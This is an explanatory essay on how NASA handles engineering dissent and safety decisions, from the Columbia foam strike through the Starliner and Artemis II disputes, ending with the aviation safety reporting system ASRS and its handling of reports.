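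The team relied on a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. For a given shape and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the debris's diameter. Engineers had tested the formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but they estimated this one at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. No test supported discounting this result for debris of this size, but the engineers did so because the formula had overestimated the damage in small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer.

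The engineers treated the wing's leading edge in a similar way. Its panels were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a different material from the tiles. A formula based on ice impacts predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam striking at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the foam would not break through because it was lighter than ice. Calvin Schomburg, the expert managers consulted most, also expected only minor damage, but his expertise was in tiles.

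So many engineers came to the team's briefing on 24 January that some stood in the hallway. The presenters stressed how uncertain their results were but concluded that they had found no safety-of-flight issue. An hour later, Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the charts and mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack said yes. The strike does not appear in the minutes of the meeting.

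On 26 January, after the team had finished its last case, Rocha himself wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue. In the same e-mail he complained that managers had been told the analysis was complete when it was not. The next day a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers whether they agreed with the conclusion, and all of them did, though most of the engineers still wanted photographs.

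### What a photograph could have changed

Notes that the Board obtained give Ham's reason for dropping the request: even if NASA saw damage, it could do nothing about it. This was the decisive assumption. The earlier rule for stopping a launch, p × L > C, needs one more factor here: q, the chance that the pictures would lead to a rescue. With C as the cost of taking them, pictures are worth taking when

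p × q × L > C

With invented figures of 1% for p, 25% for q and $1 billion for L, the images would be worth $2.5 million, far more than a few hours of interrupted experiments. But if q is zero, they are worthless to the crew however large p is. So if Ham was right that nothing could be done, she did not need to settle the dispute about foam.

At the Board's request, NASA later studied what it could have done. The crew could have inspected the wing on a spacewalk and then rationed supplies, which would have made the air last until 15 February. NASA could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to launch on 10 February by working around the clock, without skipping any necessary tests. The Board called this rescue "challenging but feasible". It would have required a flawless countdown and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. Patching the wing in orbit was much less promising.

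The study assumed that managers would ask for pictures by 18 January and know about the damage before the 22nd. On that timetable, the five days between Page's request and Hale's telephone call may have mattered more than the cancellation. Nobody knows whether the pictures would have shown the hole. None of the managers running the flight had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to find out.

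### A request that never became an objection

Before the Challenger launch, a vice-president of the contractor Thiokol advised NASA not to fly, and everyone on the conference call heard him. In 2003 no one formally told Ham that Columbia might be lost unless she acted. She heard of a request for photographs, but the managers she asked could not name a requirement for it, and she then received an analysis that found no danger. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had been right about the cold, the Columbia engineers were wrong about the damage, but they were right that they did not know enough.

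The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers required engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden of proof before the Challenger launch, but the Columbia engineers were asking for much less. Photographing the shuttle would have interrupted some experiments, while the temperature limit Thiokol proposed could have grounded the shuttle for much of the winter. Team members also told the Board that they expected ridicule from colleagues and managers if they challenged the prevailing view on safety. After the accident, managers said that engineers with a safety concern were obliged to speak up. The Board replied that leaders had a corresponding and perhaps greater duty to create ways for engineers to be heard.

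NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but challenged nothing. When a manager in the headquarters safety office asked O'Connor about images, O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. On 29 January the same manager discussed a military offer of pictures with the head of space flight, who accepted it only if it would not interfere with other work, and the military took no pictures.

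In its first briefings to the Board, NASA said any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board found that this did not reflect reality. After Challenger, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere. Safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it was still in place in 2003. The Board also blamed reliance on past success, schedule pressure and an informal chain of command that bypassed NASA's own rules. It warned that replacing the managers involved would not solve these problems.

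NASA did replace some of them, and Hale took over the mission management team. Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle mission management team gets major revamp* reports his announcement that the team would have new members and that outside experts would coach its managers in making decisions.

### Technical authority

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, by three engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), describes the agency's response. NASA first proposed giving selected engineers warrants that would make them independent of the projects they judged, following the model of a Navy submarine safety programme. It later dropped the warrants in favour of a system closer to the one Goddard already had, and applied that system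 to all its space projects.

In this system, authority passes from the Administrator, the head of NASA, to the chief engineer, the chief of safety and the chief health and medical officer. They delegate it through NASA's centres to named individuals, such as a project's chief engineer. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that these people are independent because the project does not pay them and engineering managers sign their performance appraisals. The aim is that "projects don't check their own work", as Blythe, a NASA official, puts it in *A Look Under the Hood of NPR 7120.5D*.

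A technical authority's decisions bind a project only on certain requirements. Suppose NASA's standards require a pressure tank to withstand 1.5 times its working load, and a project chooses to build it for 2.0. (The figures are invented, but the example follows one of NASA's.) The project may later give up the extra margin on its own, but it needs the technical authority's consent to go below 1.5. If the authority refuses, the project can comply, appeal or withdraw its request. On other matters, the technical authority sits on the project's boards as an adviser, and the project manager may reject the advice. NASA admits that the authority's status on those boards is "a bit fuzzy".

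This is narrower than what the Board recommended, since a project can waive requirements it set for itself. The shuttle programme's own specification banned shedding debris, so it is unclear whether a technical authority could have blocked flights after the foam strike of October 2002. Most working engineers also remain outside the system, because projects still pay for their time, and they depend on a technical authority to take up their concerns.

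NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003. The center, based at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, runs its own tests and analyses of difficult problems, and its funding does not come from the projects concerned. Engineers can bring it questions their projects have not answered. Such a group could have checked whether Crater was usable for a piece of foam as large as the one that hit Columbia. Boeing had more experienced Crater analysts in California, but the engineer who ran the formula did not consult them.

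### Formal dissent

A technical authority can refuse a waiver, but NASA also needed a procedure for someone like Rocha, who disagreed with a decision but had no power over it. In its training slides *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), NASA illustrated this need with the decisions to launch Challenger and not to seek pictures of Columbia.

NASA's current term is formal dissent, which its governance handbook defines as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that a person judges not to be in NASA's best interest, and important enough for higher management to review promptly (NASA, 2020). The subject need not be technical. A person can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent, which they must explicitly request.

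Ordinary disagreement does not qualify as a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* lists "I would not do it that way" and "I disagree but I can live with it" among its examples of what falls short. A dissent also needs a clear rationale, but the dissenter decides whether the issue is important enough to warrant one.

A dissent then moves upwards in stages:

1. The dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint memo. It sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. In urgent cases they can present it orally and write it up later.
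2. They take it to the next level of management. If the dispute is between a project and a technical authority, it goes up both chains at once. The level above that also receives notice, so that it can prepare or step in.
3. The manager at that level decides, and the decision goes into the project's records and to the dissenter.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to the next level, and so on up to the Administrator. The manager who made the original decision must help with the appeal.

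NASA forbids suppressing dissent or punishing people for it. In the earlier calculation about the silent engineer, the procedure raises her chance of a hearing, and the ban is meant to reduce the harm she expects from speaking up. The hearing is easier to guarantee. Managers must pass on a memo, but no rule can stop colleagues from thinking less of its author, and the Columbia engineers feared ridicule.

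The procedure allows work to continue while a dissent is unresolved. According to the 2007 slides, a manager should settle the dissent before acting "whenever possible", but may proceed "at risk" after informing the next level. This is reasonable for a design that engineers can still change, but an appeal decided after a launch or re-entry comes too late. The chief of safety has a separate power to suspend work in extreme cases.

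In August 2020, NASA revised the process and renamed it from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent". Hyde and colleagues use the old term, in lower case, for everyday disagreements that a project should settle by discussion, so the new name helps to distinguish them from formal dissents. The handbook now contains two provisions that the 2007 slides lack. The director of a NASA centre may ask for a fast hearing at any level, and an authority who overrules a lower one, or disagrees with a dissent that is under appeal, must explain why. The old name still appears in places, including the handbook's section on checks and balances.

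The joint memo would have been the most useful part of the procedure in January 2003. Rocha and Ham would have had to agree on the facts. She would have learned that the team analysing the strike wanted pictures, and he would have learned that she had not meant her decision as a final answer to his request. If they still disagreed, the dispute would have gone to the shuttle programme's manager, with notice to the level above him. But Rocha would have had to start the procedure, and he chose to defer to his managers, which is close to the second of NASA's three choices. He also believed he lacked the data to persuade them. Under the current rules he would not have needed to prove that the wing had a hole, only to give a clear reason why the decision was wrong, as he did in his unsent e-mail.

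Figures on how often staff use the procedure, and with what result, would show whether people in his position now come forward. Hyde and colleagues each presented one example of a formal dissent in 2023 but gave no totals. They described a pattern they called "churn", in which a disagreement drags on without a decision to settle it. In its most common form, they wrote, a programme accepts a technical risk and people keep objecting, but nobody files a dissent. If so, a low number of dissents would not by itself mean that staff were content. Hyde and colleagues expect technical authorities to seek out people who may disagree, and NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* (2016), a message from its safety office, asks programme and project managers to do the same.

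### Two launches after Columbia

The first shuttle to fly after the accident, in July 2005, lost another large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. NASA removed that section of foam from the tank before the next flight, STS-121, but other pieces, called ice-frost ramps, could still break off. At the flight readiness review in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, O'Connor, recorded themselves as "no-go". O'Connor had deferred to the shuttle's managers over the pictures of Columbia.

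Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could inspect the shuttle in orbit and, if it was damaged, wait on the space station for a rescue, so the risk was mainly to the vehicle and the programme. He also thought a long delay would create more schedule pressure later, because NASA planned to retire the shuttle in 2010. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on record but did not fight the decision, since they too believed the crew had a way home. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely.

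In 1986 and 2003 NASA's top managers did not know what the engineers wanted. In 2006 the Administrator heard the objection, answered it and took responsibility for the risk. The four steps worked, even though the objectors were overruled. The case is weaker evidence about junior staff, because Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people in the agency and objecting was part of their job. They also acted before NASA had written the dissent procedure into the project rules explained in its 2007 slides.

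The safe landing is only weak evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The chance of a safe flight is 99% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a safe flight should raise the observer's confidence in the 1 in 100 figure only from 50% to about 52%. Managers who took more reassurance than that from a single flight would be repeating NASA's mistake with foam.

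By contrast, NASA's managers postponed the launch of Discovery on STS-119, planned for 12 February 2009, while engineers studied a possible hazard. On a flight in November 2008, a piece had broken off a valve that sends hydrogen gas back to the fuel tank to keep up the pressure. Engineers feared that on another flight a fragment could damage the pipes, so they tested what a fragment could do. A long flight readiness review on 20 February ended without approval. Engineers then did further analysis and found a better way to check valves for cracks, and Discovery flew on 15 March.

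The burden of proof lay with those who wanted to launch. The managers waited for better evidence that it was safe to fly, rather than asking the doubters to show that the valve would fail. Because the review held back the launch, no one had to appeal over a manager's head, so STS-119 is better evidence about the review than about formal dissent. No one can know whether the valve would have failed in February, so the benefit of the delay is as uncertain as it was when Debus insisted on an extra Redstone test in 1961. NASA could also tolerate the delay. Later disputes, over the Starliner capsule and the Artemis II mission around the Moon, tested the procedure harder.

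### The letter of July 2025

In July 2025, a group of current and former NASA staff used the language of formal dissent to oppose White House plans for the agency. Daleo (2025), in *NASA Personnel Warn of 'Dire' Consequences of Proposed Cuts*, reports that more than 280 people addressed a letter to Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary and interim NASA administrator. They objected to "rapid and wasteful changes", including budget cuts and possible job losses. They warned that these threatened human safety as well as science and national security, and described a "culture of fear" that kept employees silent. The administration dismissed their complaints and defended its emphasis on human spaceflight.

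NASA's definition does not exclude such a subject, since it covers institutional decisions as well as technical ones. But the procedure is designed for a dissenter who can meet the decision-maker, agree with them on the facts and take the dispute to someone higher. The signatories addressed the Administrator's office directly. That office is the last level of appeal, so the procedure cannot be used to appeal a decision made in the White House.

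## Starliner and Artemis II: dissent at NASA from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the International Space Station on a test flight that NASA expected to last one or two weeks. Thrusters failed on the way. After a summer of argument, NASA sided with those urging caution and sent the capsule home empty. The two astronauts returned in March 2025 in a Dragon, a capsule made by Boeing's competitor SpaceX. Nobody was hurt, but investigators appointed by NASA still found that people with concerns had struggled to be heard. NASA released their report on 19 February 2026. That day the agency was also rehearsing the launch of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Artemis II had its own dispute, over the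 capsule's heat shield.

### A capsule that NASA did not own

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and then depended on Russia to reach the International Space Station. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. The companies own their spacecraft and NASA buys rides, according to *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

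This arrangement made hazards harder for NASA's engineers to notice because they saw less of the evidence. The auditors found that NASA had only limited rights to Boeing's data from flight simulator training and did not use those rights, so it never fully analysed the failures that occurred in simulations. They also found that NASA was initially overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience and its use of parts that had already flown.

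Starliner's service module, which the capsule sheds before re-entry, carries small thrusters that turn the craft and nudge it towards the station. Tests before the first flight showed that these thrusters might get hotter than the limits for which engineers had qualified them. Qualifying a part means testing it over the whole range of conditions it will meet in use. On the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, a coding error made the capsule fire its thrusters at the wrong time, and it used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. On the second, in 2022, it reached the station, but three of the service module's thrusters failed, as Aerospace America recounts.

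NASA and Boeing investigated both flights. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, said that investigators often stopped before finding even the direct cause, and applied a fix or "accepted the issue as an unexplained anomaly". In some cases, he said, the diagnosis was wrong. NASA then accepted the risk of thruster trouble on the crewed flight. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), the fullest press account of the investigation, quotes the finding that NASA did this "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues" and so misjudged how severe the danger was.

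Vaughan's normalisation of deviance fits this sequence well. Thrusters failed, the capsule got home, and managers went on treating the failure as a known risk. The shuttle's engineers at least had a calculated limit for O-ring erosion, though it proved wrong, but nobody could confidently calculate one for the thrusters without knowing why they had failed.

Investigators also found a flaw in the system that slows the capsule to leave orbit. NASA required this system to keep working after any two failures, but it could not. According to SpaceQ (2026), the flaw had been in the design since early development, and nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

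### Always six months from launch

During the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a scheduled launch date for 41 months, or about two-thirds of the time. The date kept slipping a little at a time. The investigators wrote that this constant closeness to launch had restricted the work on reducing risk, tired the staff and damaged trust. A long delay announced at the start might have done less harm. If a proper test of the thrusters takes nine months (a hypothetical figure), a manager who expects to launch in five will judge that there is no time for it, and will judge the same after the next slip. Three years can pass this way without anyone starting the test.

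They named three root causes, none of them a piece of hardware:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it without enough knowledge of the spacecraft to accept it as a service.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and it relied on subcontractors without enough oversight, so the thrusters operated outside the range for which they had qualified.
- NASA's commercial crew programme put the success of both companies ahead of technical rigour.

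The third cause is production pressure that arose from a reasonable precaution. NASA wanted two companies able to fly to the station so that it could still get there if one had to stop flying. This gave managers a reason to tolerate risk in Starliner, the weaker of the two craft. Isaacman said witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

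Much less is known about dissent before the launch than during the flight, and the most vivid testimony is about what happened after the capsule docked. The root causes explain why NASA's engineers may not have known enough to object, but they do not establish whether any engineers objected to flying a crew and were overruled. Neither NASA's announcement nor The Space Review's account mentions a formal dissent against the launch.

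### Five thrusters on approach

Starliner launched on 5 June 2024. As it neared the station, five of the service module's thrusters shut down. The capsule could no longer move forward and had less control over where its nose pointed. Wilmore flew it by hand within 250 metres of the station while the thrusters were test-fired one after another, a technique planned before the flight. Four of the five recovered, and the capsule docked.

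The investigators approved of the decision to continue, because backing away for another attempt or heading straight back to Earth could have made the thruster problems worse. But Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander, recalls in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) a concern at the time that without some recovery, neither docking nor a return to Earth would be controllable. Seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds also leaked during the mission.

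With the astronauts safe on the station, NASA and Boeing had time to study the problem. Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters' valves swelled when hot and blocked the flow of propellant. The engineers could not work out how much use would bring the problem back. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, gave this uncertainty as one of his main reasons for not putting the crew on board, according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

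### The argument over the way home

Wilmore and Williams could return in Starliner, or stay on the station for months and return in a Dragon. Managers at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme indicated that they expected the two to return in Starliner. The station programme, the flight operations staff and NASA's technical authorities were not convinced.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the findings at length. Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with the management scholars Amy Edmondson and Richard Bohmer, sees the same pattern here. Many participants thought the managers had made up their minds before hearing everyone and were pushing to undock before anyone had resolved the technical concerns. One interviewee described opposing them as "pushing a rock uphill". Another recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving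 in one direction and that's what he wants." The technical authorities, whose independence NASA had built up after Columbia, felt undervalued or ignored. NASA had to intervene through its governance system to ensure more analysis before the final decision.

The meetings made it harder to object. The mission management team published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Technical staff said they lacked time to study the data between meetings. Interviewees remembered yelling, and several brought up unprofessional behaviour before investigators asked about it.

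Some participants also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal after the Challenger launch, and the engineers who studied Columbia's wing had faced it too. Precourt thought NASA should have ruled Starliner out for the return and planned on another vehicle until it learned how to prevent the failures, but many people believed NASA was instead working towards proving Starliner safe for the return.

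Some interviewees traced the managers' attitude to their years with the shuttle. A shuttle crew usually had no other way down, so engineers in a crisis looked for the best way of flying the damaged craft. This habit could mislead them when another capsule was available, as one was in 2024. Suppose, using invented figures, that a damaged capsule has a 1 in 20 chance of killing its crew. They should take the ride if they will certainly die by staying in orbit. But if another capsule can bring them home with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, riding in the damaged one is ten times as dangerous as it needs to be. Starliner's crew had also finished the parts of the test that required people on board by the time they docked, so the test had little to gain from their riding back in it.

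### Two accounts of the same summer

NASA announced on 24 August that Starliner would return without its crew. The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised how the agency reached this decision. Congress established the Panel, whose members are outside experts, after the Apollo 1 fire to advise NASA on safety. The Panel wrote that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice", and that NASA had demanded proof of safety rather than making dissenters prove danger. A year later, the investigators described technical authorities who felt ignored and objectors who felt that the burden of proof was on them.

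The two accounts may describe different moments. Panel members had sat in on flight readiness reviews and spoken with senior officials. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, many of whom had been through the weeks of meetings before the question reached NASA's leaders. NASA did eventually refuse to fly the crew on Starliner because nobody could show that the thrusters would hold. It may have put the burden of proof in the right place in August even if many of its staff had carried that burden themselves in June and July. The Panel's view also changed. Its 2024 report already noted confusion between a Boeing-led meeting that assessed data and a NASA-led board that then asked for more, and by December 2025 Precourt was describing a summer of unclear authority.

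The interviews record perceptions, and people gave them knowing that NASA had decided against bringing the crew home in Starliner, which makes it easier to remember having doubted that plan. Steve Stich, who managed the commercial crew programme, told reporters in September 2024 that there had been "some tension in the room" but no yelling or screaming. He may have meant the last meetings, since the investigators found that relations improved late in the mission, after Boeing changed key people. Still, hindsight is unlikely to explain so many complaints from people at different levels. The investigators also concluded that crew safety was the primary subject of discussion throughout, so nothing here suggests that managers were indifferent to the crew.

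Starliner landed in New Mexico in September 2024. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving one axis of control without a backup. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. The Panel thought the failure confirmed that the August decision was wise, while The Space Review pointed out that astronauts on board would have come home safely. Neither observation does much to settle whether the decision was right, because in August the engineers were worried about the service module's thrusters, which have a different design, and they had to judge a risk they could not calculate.

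### Nothing yet to dissent from

Rumours of formal dissents circulated during the summer. About a week and a half before the decision, NASA officials said there was no consensus yet and therefore nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the agency's chief of safety, said managers had asked people whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, and most had wanted more work done. He also said he had been concentrating on "combating organizational silence", even if this slowed NASA down. After the decision, officials called it unanimous and said nobody had formally dissented from the choice of how to bring the crew home.

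The officials' explanation is correct for the final choice but less convincing for the weeks before it. A few weeks into the flight, Stich told reporters that the plan was to return the astronauts on Starliner. NASA's definition of formal dissent covers actions as well as decisions, so an engineer could have objected to the plan. But people who felt the outcome was already fixed had no single decision to challenge, and appealing against a plan is awkward when managers describe it as still open. The memo must set out what each side recommends, and the managers could have replied that they too were waiting for the tests.

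In 2024 the technical authorities needed more analysis of Starliner. They had the standing to insist on it, and they got it. Rodney Rocha had made a similar request in 2003, for photographs of Columbia's wing, but NASA's managers turned it down without asking his team. The structure NASA built after Columbia seems to have worked in this respect, though with far more friction than its designers intended.

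### The case for declaring a mishap early

NASA classifies a serious event as a mishap if it causes injury, destroys property or makes a mission fail. It can also declare a "high-visibility close call" if senior leaders judge that an incident has great consequences for a programme or will attract great public or political interest. It did so after Starliner's first uncrewed flight and after an astronaut's helmet filled with water on a 2013 spacewalk. In the summer of 2024, NASA declared neither a mishap nor a high-visibility close call, although Starliner's crew had briefly lost control of the spacecraft near the International Space Station.

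At a public meeting in December 2025, the Panel argued that this omission had prolonged the dispute. A declaration gives NASA's safety office responsibility for the investigation. Susan Helms, who chairs the Panel, said it also ensures that investigators are independent of the teams involved in the incident. Without a declaration, most of the people examining the thrusters that summer worked for the programme and the company that wanted Starliner to succeed. The Panel found that nobody was sure who owned the risk or had the authority to decide. Precourt said a timely declaration after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication about both.

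These declarations also matter to later programmes, because NASA ties its official investigation reports to them. An undeclared event can therefore disappear from the records that engineers on those programmes search. Mark Sirangelo, another member, added that an early declaration lets the investigating team form sooner.

The Panel's argument is strongest on independence. It is less certain that a declaration would have calmed the argument over the crew's return, because an independent investigation can take months and NASA had to choose a way home within weeks. The managers closest to the flight would also still have supplied most of the data. But a declaration would have given everyone a clear starting point, since NASA could not easily announce a serious mishap in a spacecraft and then expect objectors to prove that the spacecraft was dangerous.

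The rule also left too much to the judgement of people with reasons not to make a declaration. A declaration embarrasses a programme and its contractor, and a manager who believes the craft is basically sound will see little need for one. In a recommendation summarised in SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, the Panel therefore asked NASA to rewrite the rule so that any abnormal event affecting the safety of a crew or spacecraft unambiguously requires a timely declaration.

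NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, when it released the investigation in February 2026. The category begins at $2 million in damage, and Isaacman said the costs had exceeded that threshold a hundredfold. It also covers an unexpected loss of controlled flight, and NASA cited the loss of manoeuvrability, which it had known about since the day of docking, as one of its grounds. The Inspector General's auditors found that NASA took 21 months to classify the event, and they blamed ambiguous rules.

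### Boeing's reply and the changes since

Boeing did not take part in the press conference. In a written statement, it thanked NASA for a thorough investigation and did not dispute the findings. It said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" since the flight and had made cultural changes in line with the report's findings. It also said it remained committed to NASA's aim of having two providers.

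Isaacman put much of the blame on his own agency. He said, "We accepted the vehicle," and promised "leadership accountability". He had reasons to be frank about decisions made under his predecessors, and he had flown twice in SpaceX's Dragon. But NASA commissioned the investigation in February 2025, and the team finished it in November, before he took office.

By June 2026 the Panel could list several changes. Panel member Kent Rominger said that NASA had clarified who does what during a mission and had set up a team to ensure that a comprehensive plan for qualifying the propulsion system is in place before the next flight. NASA and Boeing had both changed leaders, and their mission managers now worked together directly. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* also reports his remark that the two sides were trying to improve trust. These steps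 address the confusion over authority, but it is harder to tell whether an engineer would now find it easier to object. The investigators' survey had found low ratings for how well the teams worked together, and NASA could learn something by repeating it.

NASA said in September 2026 that Boeing had altered Starliner's service module to keep the thrusters cooler and that an uncrewed flight would test the change. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) gives the launch date as January 2027. Boeing and NASA will not finish redesigning the thruster valves until after that flight. The next flight is due to carry astronauts by 2028, so the new valves will first fly with people on board unless NASA adds another test flight.

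NASA also intends to buy a fifth and sixth Starliner flight, and its officials still want two crew vehicles. They have good reason to, since SpaceX does not plan to fly Dragon indefinitely. But the desire for a second provider was one of the three root causes that investigators identified, and it will still put pressure on managers when they next decide whether Starliner is ready.

### The Artemis II heat shield

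Artemis I sent an empty Orion capsule around the Moon in late 2022. Its heat shield was made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away gradually, carrying heat away with it. During the return, pieces of the charred layer broke off in more than 100 places, which engineers had not expected. The capsule landed safely.

In December 2024, after a two-year investigation, NASA announced why Orion's heat shield had cracked. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen again and then made its final descent. During the gentler heating between the dip and the descent, gas formed inside the Avcoat faster than it could escape, and the pressure cracked the outer layer. Artemis II already had its heat shield fitted, so NASA decided to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

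Critics objected that NASA was about to fly a crew with a heat shield that had a known defect. In January 2026, NASA engineers presented their case to some of these critics at a meeting with reporters present. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut, came away persuaded that the mission could fly safely. Charles Camarda, another former astronaut, who had been on the first shuttle flight after the loss of Columbia, was not persuaded. He maintained that NASA did not understand the heat shield's cracking well enough to predict it.

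They disagree about how far an explanation can be trusted outside the conditions in which engineers tested it. If trapped gas caused the damage, a path that gives the gas less chance to build up should reduce the damage. But if engineers cannot calculate how a crack starts and spreads, they may be wrong about how the material will behave on the new path. Columbia's engineers had relied on the Crater formula for a piece of foam 400 times as large as those in its tests. NASA was in a better position with Orion because it had spent two years studying a damaged heat shield. But it had less room for error than with Starliner, because a crew returning from the Moon cannot wait on a station for a second capsule to take them home, so any objection had to succeed before launch.

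The meeting was an unusual way to hear dissent. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers in a private discussion, and the officials who could have stopped the launch never learned of it. In January 2026 the critics could question NASA's engineers directly, with journalists there to report the answers. But an engineer with private doubts may be less willing to voice them in front of the press when colleagues are defending the agency's position. The meeting showed that NASA would listen to Olivas and Camarda, prominent outsiders whose careers no longer depended on the agency. It is weaker evidence of how NASA treats a junior employee with the same objection.

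At the Starliner press conference a few weeks later, officials argued that the Moon programme was different because NASA owns much of the design and oversees the subcontractors more directly. That argument addresses the first root cause identified by the Starliner investigation, NASA's lack of knowledge, but not Camarda's complaint that nobody inside or outside NASA had the necessary knowledge.

### What the landing can settle

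Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. This rules out the claim that the heat shield was bound to fail, but a critic could have expected the crew to survive and still thought the risk of disaster far too high. If the chance of disaster is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, the figures used earlier for Discovery's 2006 flight, each safe landing multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by only 1.1. Starting from even odds, it would take 32 safe landings in a row to reach 20 to 1, since 1.1³² is about 21, and NASA will fly this heat shield on this path far fewer times than that.

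A post-flight inspection can reveal much more, because measurable damage is common even when disasters are rare. If NASA's explanation is right, engineers should find that the recovered heat shield lost much less charred material than the one on Artemis I. Heavy losses, or cracks where little gas should have been trapped, would support Camarda even though the crew was safe. Light damage would support NASA's account of the cause, at least for this flight path. It would not show that the engineers had enough evidence in January to be confident of that result, which was the point on which Olivas and Camarda disagreed.

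## Confidential reporting in aviation, and Boeing's internal channel

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots. According to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also had the information.

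NASA (2026) traces its Aviation Safety Reporting System to this accident. Anyone in aviation can use the system to report a hazard, a mistake or a near miss.

### What happens to a report

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but soon decided that more people would report if someone else received the reports, because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules. NASA, which cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, has run the system since April 1976.

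The system is confidential, not anonymous, because NASA knows at first who sent each report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. The reporter fills in a form. A strip at the top carries their name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They pass on reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
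3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details, which would be impossible if the report were anonymous.
4. The analysts remove everything that could identify the people involved. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, keep no copy, and destroy the original report.
5. If the report describes a hazard that someone could correct, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation with the authority to do so. This can happen before the full analysis is finished. Selected reports also go into a public database.

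As of 2021, according to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody had breached this confidentiality while NASA ran the system.

### A limited pardon

The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller, and act on that. The report then has a second use. The FAA can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

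- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the work.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The deadline matters because it stops pilots from waiting to see whether anyone noticed. As an example with invented figures, suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. Spending half an hour on a report then saves the pilot an expected $1,000. Unlike the engineer in the earlier calculation, who lost money by speaking up, this pilot gains by reporting.

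The FAA's penalty waiver appeals most to people who have made a mistake. A mechanic who reports a confusing manual, for example, has no penalty to avoid. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so someone who fears their employer has to rely on NASA to remove names from reports.

### The airlines' own programmes

Airlines now forward most of the reports NASA receives. In a 2025 filing, the *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them, or 85%. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

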